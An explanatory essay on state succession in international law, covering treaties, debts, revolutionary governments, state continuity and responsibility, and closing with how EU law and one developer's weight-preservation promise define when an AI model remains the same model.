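Dumberry argues that article 34 is wrong for bilateral treaties, and that all new states should start without them. His argument depends on why the Commission gave former colonies a clean slate. For multilateral treaties, it wanted to protect their right to self-determination. For bilateral treaties, its reason was what it called the "personal equation", meaning that each country negotiates with the other's size, wealth and interests in mind. If France makes a trade deal with a large federation, nobody can infer that France would have given the same terms to a small country that later leaves the federation.

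That reason has nothing to do with colonialism, so Dumberry sees no ground for protecting France's consent when a colony becomes independent but ignoring it when a federation collapses. The drafting history supports him. In 1971 Waldock gave the reasons for requiring consent under the heading "New States". The 1972 draft moved them into the part on former colonies, and the Commission hardly mentioned bilateral treaties when it wrote the rule for other new states. Dumberry suspects the Commission did not realize that the rule would cover bilateral treaties.

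Dumberry doubts that a reluctant partner could often use article 34's exception for radically changed conditions successfully, which weakens one possible defense of the article. The Commission modeled the exception on the ordinary rule that lets a state end a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and courts apply that rule strictly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to escape a dam treaty from its communist years, holding that neither the change of political system nor the project's falling profitability was enough.

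Dumberry is persuasive about the treaty partner, but his argument does less to show that the new state should be released from the treaty. A rule that let the partner decide whether to keep the treaty would respect the partner's consent equally well, and would stop a state from escaping its promises by splitting up. The best reason for release, which the Commission adopted in 1974 and the conference discarded, is that the new state's people had no real part in making the treaty. That is true of some breakaway provinces, but not of a republic whose politicians helped run the federation.

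### What states did after 1989

*Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists 23 parties to the 1978 Convention. Eleven of them were once part of Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union. The six from Yugoslavia joined by succession, meaning they inherited Yugoslavia's membership.

The French lawyer Brigitte Stern identified what she called a hidden defect in any such convention. A state that doesn't exist yet can't join a treaty, so the Convention does not bind a new state at the moment it becomes independent. Article 7 partly remedies this by letting a new state apply the rules to its own past succession, but only toward states that accept its offer. Slovakia made this offer in a 1995 declaration, and the Czech Republic made its own and accepted Slovakia's.

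Germany did not follow the Convention when it reunited in October 1990, and it was not bound to, because neither German state had joined it. The Commission had meant article 31 to cover a state that absorbs another, which would have kept East Germany's treaties in force in the east. Instead, the two states agreed to extend most West German treaties eastward, much as article 15 provides for transferred territory. They also agreed to consult East Germany's treaty partners about whether each of its treaties should continue, change or lapse. Most of East Germany's treaties lapsed.

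When Czechoslovakia divided in January 1993, both new states declared that they would keep its bilateral treaties. The Czech Republic then negotiated with every partner, and nearly all the treaties survived. Dumberry reads this as evidence that agreement, rather than a rule of continuity, kept them in force. Austria generally held that new states started with a clean slate, but it too settled matters by negotiation and never invoked the exception for radical change.

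Both sides have a point. The successors may have offered to keep every treaty because the Convention recommended it, and such an offer is an easy place to start negotiating. But their treaty partners did not act as though article 34 had already settled whether the treaties continued.

### When an investor relies on the old treaty

Governments that are willing to negotiate can manage without a clear rule. Companies have more trouble, because they rely on an investment treaty to take a foreign government to arbitration, and their claim fails if the treaty did not survive the succession.

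Canada and the Soviet Union had such a treaty, which came into force in June 1991, six months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Everyone accepted that the treaty still bound Russia, the Soviet Union's continuator. Transnational Dispute Management's *Gold Pool JV Ltd v Republic of Kazakhstan* (2021) reproduces the opening of an English judgment, which describes Kazakhstan as only a successor. Two companies nevertheless used the treaty against Kazakhstan.

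World Wide Minerals, a Canadian mining company, started arbitration in 2013 over a failed uranium investment. According to IISD's *Procedural Fidelity or Fatal Flaw*, Kazakhstan counted as a successor to the treaty in that case. Another company, Gold Pool, claimed more than $900 million for an investment it said it had lost in 1997. Stevens & Bolton's *Independence Day* explains that Gold Pool admitted Canada and Kazakhstan had never signed a succession agreement, but argued that they had made an implied one. Its arbitrators disagreed and rejected the claim in July 2020. Kazakhstan's statement on the case, which the investment-law database italaw reproduces, cites new evidence as one reason the two tribunals differed.

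The English courts then dealt with both cases. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Gold Pool JV Limited v The Republic of Kazakhstan* (2022) summarizes Mr Justice Andrew Baker's ruling that Gold Pool's arbitrators did have jurisdiction, and his decision to send the claim back to them. Kazakhstan also tried to reopen the earlier World Wide Minerals decision with fresh evidence. CIS Arbitration's *London High Court* reports that the judge thought its case was arguable but had come far too late.

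These cases are the best practical argument for article 34, under which the treaty would have continued automatically, but neither Canada nor Kazakhstan had joined the Convention. Agreement by conduct is a reasonable idea, but to apply it, arbitrators had to search the diplomatic record of the 1990s for a decision that the two governments may never have made.

Macau passed from Portugal to China in 1999. Sanum, a Macau company, brought a claim against Laos under the 1993 investment treaty between China and Laos, complaining of unfair taxes. Both governments said the treaty did not apply. Under article 15, the "moving treaty frontiers" rule, China's treaties extend to territory it acquires unless the treaty or other evidence shows otherwise. The 1993 treaty did not mention Macau.

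The arbitrators accepted the claim in December 2013. Laos challenged their decision in Singapore's High Court and won, relying on diplomatic notes in which it and China agreed that the treaty did not cover Macau. The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in September 2016, as Wolters Kluwer's *Sanum v. Laos (Part I)* recounts. It gave little weight to the notes, which the governments had written only after the arbitrators ruled.

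The Court of Appeal was right to be suspicious, because otherwise two governments could stop a treaty from applying as soon as an investor started winning. The stronger objection to the ruling is based on China's original intentions. China had promised to let Macau keep its own economic system and generally decided separately whether to extend its treaties there, so a Macau investor in 1999 could hardly have assumed that this one applied.

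### The river treaty that bound Slovakia

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two linked dam systems on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo on the Slovak side and Nagymaros in Hungary, for electricity, flood control and shipping. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own territory. On May 19, 1992, Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October and dissolved at the end of the year.

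The International Court of Justice held in *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) that Hungary had wrongly abandoned its work on the project and that its notice of termination had not ended the treaty. Hungary's fallback argument was that a two-party treaty ends when one of its parties ceases to exist. Hungary and Slovakia had exchanged lists of treaties to decide which would continue, but had never agreed on this one.

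Slovakia accepted that there was no agreement, but argued that article 34 was customary law and automatically kept the treaty in force. It also argued that article 12 protected the treaty because the treaty was tied to a particular stretch of river.

The International Court of Justice declined to decide whether article 34 was customary law and relied instead on article 12, which it held to be customary law. The treaty was partly a joint investment, but it also provided for a single large complex of structures at fixed places on both countries' territory. It moved the main international shipping lane into a new canal, which affected everyone who used the Danube. The Court noted that the International Law Commission had listed treaties on water rights and river navigation as likely examples of territorial treaties. It concluded that the treaty had bound Slovakia since January 1, 1993. The Slovak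 Spectator's *the hague duel vote highlights* gives the vote on this point as twelve to three.

Article 12's wording was a problem for Slovakia because it protects the rights and obligations that a territorial treaty creates but does not mention the treaty itself. The Court explained that the drafters were thinking of treaties that had lapsed after fixing a boundary, and that the whole of a treaty still in force would bind the successor.

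This part of the judgment is hard to accept in full. The shipping lane plainly concerns the river and other states that use it, but an agreement to share the cost of a power station is an ordinary bargain between two governments. The Court did not explain why the cost-sharing terms should survive because they appear in the same treaty. Keeping the whole treaty did make practical sense, since neither side could run half of an integrated system.

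Despite its victory, Slovakia did not get the project it had inherited. The Court accepted that there was no longer any point in building the Nagymaros dam. It told the two countries to negotiate, to run the existing dam jointly unless they agreed otherwise, and to compensate each other for their breaches.

### Do human rights stay with the people?

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, made a similar claim about people in its General Comment 26 of 1997. In its view, the Covenant's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, who, once protected, keep that protection through a change of government, a breakup or a succession, whether or not the new rulers want to continue it. The Committee issued the comment after North Korea tried to withdraw from the Covenant, which has no withdrawal clause.

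Dumberry's objection to automatic succession has little force for human rights treaties. When a state promises not to torture its own citizens, the size of the country makes no difference to its treaty partners. A clean slate would also take protection away from the people self-determination is supposed to help.

State practice is less clear. Bosnia and Croatia notified the United Nations that they had succeeded to the Covenant, but several former Soviet republics joined as new parties. Kazakhstan did not ratify it until 2006, although the Committee had maintained before then that the Covenant already protected people there. The Committee's comments carry authority but don't bind states, so its view has stronger support in argument than in practice. Many of the most basic rights would bind a new state anyway as customary law.

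### Dividing the debts

Treaties and debts need different rules because successor states can each owe part of a loan, but a promise not to acquire chemical weapons has to bind each of them completely.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property* (1983) deals with debts as follows:

- When states unite, the new state takes over all their debts.
- When territory changes hands, breaks away or becomes several states, and the states concerned have no agreement, each successor takes an "equitable proportion".
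- A former colony takes none of the colonial power's debt unless the two agree otherwise, and the agreement must not endanger the new state's economy.

The 1983 Convention needed fifteen ratifications to come into force and still lacked them in 2005. Its rules on debt cover only what a state owes to another state, an international organization or another subject of international law, which excludes debts to ordinary banks and bondholders. The debt must also have arisen in conformity with international law, which leaves room to dispute odious debts, those a regime ran up against its own people's interests.

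There is no formula for an equitable proportion. Suppose a federation owes foreign governments $80 billion and splits in two. The smaller successor has 25 percent of the people, 35 percent of the economic output and 40 percent of the state's property. Its share would be $20 billion by population, $28 billion by output or $32 billion by property. The only factor the Convention names is the property, rights and interests that pass to the successor in relation to the debt. If $10 billion of the total paid for a power station in the smaller state, that state should presumably take on that debt along with the station. The Convention is much less helpful for money borrowed to pay for salaries or the army.

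The Czech Republic and Slovakia mostly avoided the problem. They allocated assets and debts by location where they could and split the rest two to one, roughly the ratio of their populations. The Soviet republics first agreed on shares of the foreign debt, with Russia's at about 61 percent. Russia then took on all of the debt in return for the other republics' shares of Soviet assets abroad. Creditors had reason to prefer this arrangement because it left them with one large debtor instead of a dozen poor ones.

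### How Yugoslavia's successors shared its debts

Yugoslavia's successors could not agree so quickly, partly because the government in Belgrade insisted that its state was the old Yugoslavia, not a successor. Lenders therefore acted first. In December 1992 the International Monetary Fund decided that Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and divided its assets and liabilities in the Fund among five successors, using measures of their economic weight. The five did not sign a succession agreement until June 2001, and it used different percentages to divide most of Yugoslavia's financial assets abroad.

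| Successor | Share in the IMF's 1992 division | Share of most foreign financial assets, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 36.52% | 38% |
| Croatia | 28.49% | 23% |
| Slovenia | 16.39% | 16% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20% | 15.5% |
| Macedonia | 5.40% | 7.5% |

The successors first assigned debts to whichever state had benefited from them. If a loan had paid for a factory or a road in Croatia, Croatia took it over. They divided by percentage only the debts they could not assign this way. This is close to what the 1983 Convention recommends, although the percentages depended on bargaining.

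Private lenders also negotiated over Yugoslavia's debt. A 1988 refinancing agreement let commercial banks pursue borrowers and guarantors across the country for the whole debt it covered. In the mid-1990s Slovenia agreed to take on 18 percent of that debt, more than its share at the IMF, in exchange for release from the rest, an arrangement close to a novation.

When Yugoslavia collapsed, many ordinary savers had foreign currency in banks with branches in several republics, and their accounts were frozen. Slovenia argued that each successor state should repay the savers on its own territory. The successors' 2001 agreement left the question to further talks, which failed. After the savers had waited more than twenty years, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Ališić* (2014) that Slovenia was responsible for savings at the Sarajevo branch of a bank based in Ljubljana, and Serbia for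 those at the Tuzla branch of a bank based in Belgrade. The court ruled this way largely because the two states owned the banks and controlled what remained of them.

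## When is a state still the same state after revolution or breakup?

Even a violent revolution leaves the same state in place with the same obligations. There is no settled test for whether a state survives a breakup. In practice, one of the parts counts as the old state if it claims to be that state and both the other parts and most foreign governments accept the claim.

### A usurper's contracts

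In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the army to overthrow the president. He held an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and adopted a new constitution. He left for Europe in August 1919, and his government fell the next month. In August 1920 the restored Congress annulled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco, along with some of the banknotes his government had issued.

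This law harmed two British companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 notes of 1,000 colones each, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held the right to look for oil in about half the country. Britain took up their claims and agreed with Costa Rica to have William Howard Taft, the U.S. Chief Justice and a former president, decide them.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a real government because he took power in breach of the constitution of 1871. In the award, published as the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), Taft replied that on this view no revolution could ever create a government. He asked instead whether Tinoco had controlled the country without a rival and done what governments usually do, and found that he had for about two years. Even a committee of the restored government, recalling Tinoco's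 election, had written that "sad to relate, the country applauded!" Tinoco's government was therefore part of the continuous government of Costa Rica, and its acts could bind the state.

Twenty states had recognized Tinoco, but the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control, so he gave little weight to the American refusal, which was based on how Tinoco had gained power rather than whether he held it. Costa Rica also objected that Britain could not rely on a government it had refused to recognize. Taft saw no unfairness, because Costa Rica had not changed its position in reliance on Britain's refusal.

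Costa Rica lost on the principle but won nearly everything else. Taft held that the two claims had to be valid against Tinoco's own government under the law then in force, and found that neither was.

The bank accepted a deposit of a million colones in July 1919, and its own agent testified that people already knew then that the Tinocos were about to leave. Taft traced the deposit to payments of $100,000 to Tinoco for his trip abroad and $100,000 to his brother José Joaquín, supposedly for four years' salary and expenses as minister to Italy. The bank had to show that it had supplied money to the government "for its legitimate use", and it could not. But Costa Rica had sued the estate of José Joaquín, who had died in street violence that August, and obtained a mortgage for $100,000. Taft ordered Costa Rica to transfer the mortgage to the bank, because it could not disown the payment and also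 keep the money.

The oil concession limited the company's taxes for fifty years. Under Tinoco's constitution, only the two chambers of Congress sitting together could decide on taxes, but the Chamber of Deputies had approved the concession alone. Tinoco himself had vetoed another law for the same reason.

The ruling shows that a new government inherits the old one's defenses along with its debts. Taft's reasoning is weak where it relies on the people's acquiescence. The evidence of acquiescence is good for 1917 and 1918, but from early 1919 Tinoco ruled under martial law, and the banknotes date from that period. Taft could uphold the Tinoco government's authority to the end only because he relied mainly on its control of the country.

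### Did the Soviet Union escape the Tsar's debts?

In February 1918 the Soviet government canceled the debts of the Tsar and of the Provisional Government that had briefly replaced him, including all their foreign loans. French savers had been the largest foreign lenders. Foreign diplomats in Petrograd protested that the decree had no effect on their citizens' rights. At the 1922 Genoa conference, Soviet delegates answered that revolutionary governments did not have to honor the obligations of the governments they replaced, and cited the French revolutionaries of 1792 as precedent. They also demanded compensation for the Allied armies' intervention in the Russian civil war.

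The Soviet government refused to pay Russia's earlier debts but claimed Russian state property abroad, which it could do only if it represented the same state. A party that keeps assets on the ground that it is the old owner has a poor argument for refusing the old owner's debts.

Settlements came late. When the United States recognized the Soviet government in 1933, Moscow assigned its claims to Russian assets in America to Washington. In 1986 Britain and the Soviet Union dropped their claims against each other, and Britain used Tsarist funds held in London to pay part of what its citizens were owed. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what the bonds had once been worth, and France gave up the bondholders' claims.

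These deals are weak evidence that the debts were enforceable, because no court ordered payment and most of the original lenders were dead. But other governments did not accept that the revolution had canceled the debts, and they maintained the claims for seventy years or more. The episode is best read as a breach of the rule by a state that nobody could force to pay.

### Odious debts

In 1927, Alexander Sack, a Russian jurist in exile, proposed a narrower ground for refusing to pay. He accepted that debts normally survive a revolution, but made an exception for debts that a despotic ruler takes on to strengthen his own regime or suppress his people. If the lenders knew the purpose, he thought, the debt was personal to the regime and ended when the regime did. Lawyers call this the doctrine of odious debt, and usually require that the people did not consent, that the money did not benefit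 them, and that the lender knew this.

When Spain gave up Cuba after the war of 1898, it wanted Cuba, or the United States on Cuba's behalf, to take over loans that Spain had charged to Cuba's revenues. The American negotiators refused because Cubans had not agreed to the loans and Spain had spent much of the money fighting Cuban rebels.

Campaigners also cite the Tinoco case, and Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988) reproduces a legal digest's summary of the ruling on the bank. But the ruling gives them less support than they need. Taft asked whether the government had received the money and, if not, whether the bank knew. He did not ask whether Tinoco was a despot or whether Costa Ricans had consented to the loan. A loan to build barracks for a dictator's army would probably pass Taft's test, although it might well be odious under Alexander Sack's.

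Governments with good reasons to use the odious debt doctrine have mostly avoided it. South Africa kept paying the apartheid government's debts, and the Philippines kept paying those that Ferdinand Marcos had run up. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, American officials suggested that Iraq's debts were odious. In 2004 the main creditor governments canceled 80 percent of what Iraq owed them, but they did so because it could not afford to pay. Ecuador came closest to using the doctrine in 2008, when it stopped paying bonds that it called illegitimate. It then bought most of them back at about 35 cents on the dollar, so no court ruled on its argument.

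A new government usually needs to borrow and doesn't want to frighten lenders. Also, no court has general authority to decide which regimes were despotic, and a government judging its own predecessor is hardly impartial. Taft's test is easier to apply because a tribunal can trace the money through the accounts, as he did.

### Why Russia kept the seat and Serbia did not

After a revolution, one government claims to represent the whole state. When a state breaks up, several new governments each hold part of the old territory, and at most one can be the continuator.

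In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union was ceasing to exist. Later that month eleven republics met in Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, and supported Russia taking over the Soviet Union's membership in the United Nations, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. President Yeltsin informed the UN Secretary-General of this on December 24. Nobody objected, and Russia took the seat without a vote or a new application.

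Four of Yugoslavia's six republics had also chosen independence by the spring of 1992. On April 27 the other two, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and declared that it was the same state as the old Yugoslavia and would keep all of that state's commitments. In their view, the other four had seceded from a state that still existed.

The European Community had set up a commission of five constitutional judges, chaired by Robert Badinter of France, to advise on such questions. In its first opinion, in November 1991, the commission found that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution" because its federal bodies no longer represented all the republics and could not stop the fighting. In July 1992 it concluded that the old state had ceased to exist, that no successor could claim its memberships for itself alone, and that the Belgrade government represented a new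 state.

The Security Council and the General Assembly took the same view that September. They decided that the Federal Republic could not automatically continue the old Yugoslavia's membership, had to apply for its own, and could not take part in the Assembly's work in the meantime. But the UN's legal counsel then said that the old Yugoslavia's membership had not ended, so its flag and nameplate stayed. This arrangement lasted until Slobodan Milošević lost power. The Federal Republic applied as a new member in October 2000, and the UN admitted it on November 1.

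| | Russia | Serbia and Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old state's land | About three quarters | About two fifths |
| Share of its people | About half | About 44 percent |
| Position of the other successors | Ten republics supported the claim | The others opposed it |
| Response of other states | Accepted it without objection | Mostly rejected it |
| Result at the UN | Kept the old seat | Had to join as a new member |

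The Badinter Commission's reasons do not explain very well why Serbia and Montenegro was treated as a new state while Russia was treated as continuing the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union's federal bodies had also collapsed, its republics had left, and three of them had even declared that it no longer existed. On those facts alone, Russia should have been a new state too.

A state can also lose much of its territory and remain the same state. Turkey kept much less than the Ottoman Empire had once held, yet in 1925 an arbitrator dealing with the Ottoman debt treated the two as the same state. British India kept its UN membership in 1947 after losing the territory that became Pakistan, and Pakistan applied as a new member.

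The consent of the other successors explains the results better. They have the most to lose when one of them claims to be the old state, because it may also claim the old state's property, embassies and seats. If they agree, other governments have little reason to object. But politics also mattered. Leaving the Soviet seat empty would have reopened the question of who should be a permanent member of the Security Council, and the Council had already imposed sanctions on Belgrade over the war in Bosnia. So it is hard to say how much consent would matter if other governments found the claim inconvenient.

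States can also challenge earlier consent. Ukraine was one of the republics at Alma-Ata, but in December 2022, after Russia's invasion, its foreign ministry argued that Russia had never lawfully acquired the Soviet seat. Other states have not acted on this argument.

Whether a state legally continues an earlier one matters because most international organizations do not let a new state inherit a membership. Zimmermann and Devaney describe the organizations' practice as almost uniform on this point, with exceptions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A continuator keeps its seat because it is legally the same member.

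### Two attempts at a test

In her classic study *Identity and Continuity of States in Public International Law* (1954), Krystyna Marek rejected tests based on how much land or how many people a state keeps. She argued that a state stays the same if its international rights and obligations stay the same. This describes well what continuity means in law, but it is circular as a test. We ask whether Serbia is the same state as Yugoslavia to learn whether it has Yugoslavia's obligations, so we can't use those obligations to decide.

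James Crawford, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, starts from a strong presumption in *The Creation of States in International Law* (1979, revised in 2006) that an existing state continues to exist. In doubtful cases, he considers whether an independent political community survives in a significant part of the old territory, whether it claims to be the same state, and whether others accept that claim.

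Crawford's approach is the more useful of the two, although it does not give a definite answer. Under it, Russia's case was strong on every point. Serbia and Montenegro kept a significant part of the land and claimed to be the same state, but that claim lacked acceptance. Crawford's presumption explains why Costa Rica had to argue so hard that Tinoco had never really governed.

Other states can also refuse to accept that a state is new, and hold it responsible for what came before. After the First World War, Austria argued that it was a new republic, one of several successors to the Habsburg Empire, and should not bear the empire's responsibility for the war. The Allies rejected this argument and made peace with Austria as the defeated state.

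### Can a state survive fifty years of annexation?

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them in August, after elections that allowed only one list of candidates. The United States and many other Western governments refused to recognize the annexation, and some Baltic diplomats kept working in Washington and elsewhere for decades. When the three countries regained their independence in 1990 and 1991, they said they were the same states that had been occupied in 1940, not new ones that had left the Soviet Union.

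The Baltic states lacked the control that Tinoco had over his country, and they would have ceased to exist if control were the only test. But Taft was deciding who could act for a state whose existence nobody disputed. The Baltic claim relies on the principle that a state should not gain legal rights from its own unlawful act, so a foreign power cannot end another state by occupying it. Marek defended the continuity of the Baltic states on this ground in 1954, while there was still a reasonable chance of restoring them.

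The claim had practical effects:

- **Treaties.** The Baltic states did not consider themselves successors to Soviet treaties. They joined many treaties as new parties and revived some of their own from before 1940.
- **Property.** Britain had sold Baltic gold held in London in the 1960s as part of a settlement with the Soviet Union. In the early 1990s it gave the three countries the same quantity back.
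- **Citizenship.** Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to people who had held it in 1940 and to their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of people who had moved there under Soviet rule, and their children, had to apply, and many became stateless.

Russia has never accepted that the annexation was unlawful, and it regards Estonia's 1920 peace treaty with Soviet Russia, which fixed their border, as no longer in force. The border still follows the Soviet line, which leaves some pre-war Estonian territory in Russia. The legal claim therefore did not undo all the effects of fifty years of Soviet rule. The Baltic case still strongly supports Crawford's emphasis on acceptance, because the claim succeeded mainly with governments that had refused to recognize the annexation from the start.

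### How Serbia argued both sides

Belgrade's failed claim to be the same state as the old Yugoslavia complicated litigation at the International Court of Justice for years. Bosnia sued Belgrade in 1993 under the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that requires states to prevent and punish genocide and lets the Court decide disputes about the treaty. In 1996 the Court ruled that it could hear the case, partly because Belgrade had promised in 1992 to keep Yugoslavia's treaty commitments. According to Zimmermann and Devaney, the Court has avoided deciding whether human rights treaties pass to new states automatically.

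In 1999 Belgrade sued NATO countries for bombing it. After Milošević fell and the country joined the UN as a new member in 2000, its lawyers changed their position and argued that it had not been a member during the 1990s, so Bosnia could not have sued it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice relied on the same fact in Belgrade's own case, holding that Serbia and Montenegro had not been a UN member in 1999 and so had no right to bring the NATO claims.

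Yet in 2007 the Court decided Bosnia's case anyway, because its 1996 ruling on jurisdiction was final. It found that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but had failed to prevent the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 and to punish those responsible. In 2008 it let Croatia's case go ahead, reasoning that Serbia had joined the UN after Croatia filed suit. These rulings are hard to reconcile with each other. The Court seems to have been unwilling to dismiss genocide claims over confusion about UN membership that the UN itself had created.

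In the Croatian case, the Court also treated Belgrade's 1992 declaration as an acceptance of the Genocide Convention, although Belgrade had made it while claiming to continue the old Yugoslav state, a claim other states had rejected. Serbia therefore remained bound by a promise it had made as the old state, even though it had lost the benefits of that status.

Much of Croatia's complaint concerned events in 1991, before the Federal Republic existed, including the siege of Vukovar. On February 3, 2015, the Court held that Serbia could not itself have broken the Convention before April 27, 1992, because the Convention did not yet bind it. But the Court agreed, by eleven votes to six, to consider Croatia's alternative argument that the old Yugoslavia had broken the Convention and Serbia had inherited the responsibility.

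To win, Croatia had to prove that genocide had taken place, that the old Yugoslavia was responsible for it, and that the responsibility had passed to Serbia. The Court found large-scale killing and abuse but no proof of intent to destroy a group, which genocide requires. It dismissed the claim without deciding whether responsibility can pass to a successor state. Judge Xue wrote separately that the rules on the subject "remain to be developed".

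### Who answers for the old state's wrongs?

A continuator answers for what the old state did. Responsibility is harder to assign when the old state has disappeared or a breakaway province did the harm. Kaplane (2020), in *Succession of States in Respect of State Responsibility*, gives the plainest case, a state that commits a wrong and then dissolves into two. If the two new states agree on who will pay, their agreement applies; otherwise, there is no established rule.

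Courts have decided a few such cases on narrow grounds. In the dispute over the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice held that Slovakia might have to pay for Czechoslovakia's wrongful acts, but Slovakia had already agreed that it was the sole successor for the project. In *Bijelić v. Montenegro and Serbia* (2009), the Montenegrin police had failed for years to enforce an order giving a mother custody of her daughters. The European Court of Human Rights held Montenegro responsible rather than Serbia, which continued the state to which both had belonged, even though part of the delay came before Montenegro's independence in 2006. The result makes sense because Montenegro's own authorities had caused the harm.

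The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, adopted rules along these lines in 2015. Marcelo Kohen, who prepared them, rejected both the view that responsibility never passes to a new state and the view that it always does (Kohen 2017). Under the Institute's rules, a state that survives a separation keeps responsibility for its own acts. A new state may also owe reparation if the wrongdoer was a regional authority that later became part of its government. For example, if a province seizes a foreign company's mine without paying, then becomes independent and keeps the mine, the company would have a good case against both the new state and the old one.

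The International Law Commission tried to write its own rules, taking up the topic in 2017 with the Czech jurist Pavel Šturma in charge, according to its *Succession of States in respect of State responsibility*. His early drafts were close to the Institute's. Kaplane expected the Commission to adopt the full set by 2021, but several members and governments objected that state practice was too scarce and varied too much from case to case. Russia and Austria, among the strongest critics, accused Šturma of making responsibility pass automatically. In 2022 the Commission downgraded the drafts from articles to guidelines and dropped the exception for regional authorities from the provision on separation.

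Šturma's term ended that year, and nobody replaced him. In 2024 the Commission decided to close the topic with a report explaining why it was stopping. A shortened session in 2025 left time for only one meeting on the draft. The working group submitted its report in 2026. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) lists it along with a draft chapter on the topic for the Commission's annual report.

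The Commission's critics are right that there is little state practice to draw on. But under their preferred rule, that responsibility never passes to a successor, no one is responsible for a state's wrongs once the state is gone. People injured by a product faced the same problem when its manufacturer sold the business and dissolved, except that a dissolved state leaves no shareholders to pursue.

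## What already counts as the same AI model or agent?

There is no single answer. EU law on AI models identifies a model by the training run that produced it, while the test in EU product liability law is whether a change made the product more dangerous. At least one developer has made a promise about the weights of its retired models. Researchers have proposed tying identity to a registered legal entity, an agent's memory or a signed contract. These approaches have different purposes, and only the legal-entity proposal deals directly with contracts that an earlier system made.

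### One model from the pretraining run onward

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

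A provider needs to know whether an update creates a new model that requires new documents. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and covers everything the original provider later does to it, including fine-tuning after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that such work never produces a new model. The provider's duties apply throughout this lifecycle, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes.

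The Commission treats a model and its heavily fine-tuned descendant as one model, even if the developer releases them under different names, such as Version 4 and Version 5. If Version 5 comes from its own pretraining run, it is a new model, even if users can't tell the two apart.

If another company does the fine-tuning, though, it becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. For a model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the modification would have to take more than 10^24. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations for the most capable models and 10^23 for others.

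The same fine-tuning may therefore produce a new model or not, depending on who did it. This makes sense for a rule about documentation, because the original provider already has duties and the newcomer doesn't. But computation is a rough measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that few current modifications should reach the threshold. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have also seen institutions quickly change what a model can do with little data and far less than a third of the original computation.

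### When a change makes a new product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable when defects in their products, including software and AI systems, cause injuries or damage private property or data. The bracket supplier could not use it to recover lost business.

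The directive makes some modifications "substantial". A change qualifies if product safety rules already treat it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

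Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. If a warehouse replaces the AI model in a robot with one that drives faster than the maker planned, the warehouse may well become the robot's manufacturer. The warehouse can escape liability if the defect was in a part the change did not affect. The AI Act limits a modifier's duties in a similar way.

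A manufacturer that updates its own product stays liable. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product, but not if it comes from a software update or a substantial modification within their control.

Whether a change creates a new product here depends on risk, so a small change that disables a robot's emergency stop could create one, while replacing the robot's entire model might not.

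Both sets of rules are hard to apply to continual learning, in which a system keeps training on new experience after release. Under the AI Act guidelines, such a model stays the same model as long as the original provider does the training. If a customer instead runs nightly updates that each use 0.1 percent of the original computation, the total passes the one-third threshold after 334 nights. The customer's status then depends on whether the updates count separately or together.

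Under the directive's preamble, a product that continual learning changes substantially counts as newly on the market from the moment of the change. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, so a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. But that moment will be hard to identify if the change built up over thousands of small updates.

### Preserving the old weights

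In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released or uses significantly inside the company. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it, asking about its development and use and recording any preferences it expresses about future models. The company did not promise to act on those preferences.

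Under Anthropic's promise about predecessor models, a model's identity depends on its weights. Even when the Commission would treat two models as one because they came from the same pretraining run, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of each. It did not promise to keep the models running, so customers who rely on a retired model may still lose access to it.

The promise also depends on what happens to Anthropic. A company that absorbed it in a merger would inherit whatever legal duty the promise created, but someone who bought only the weights normally would not.

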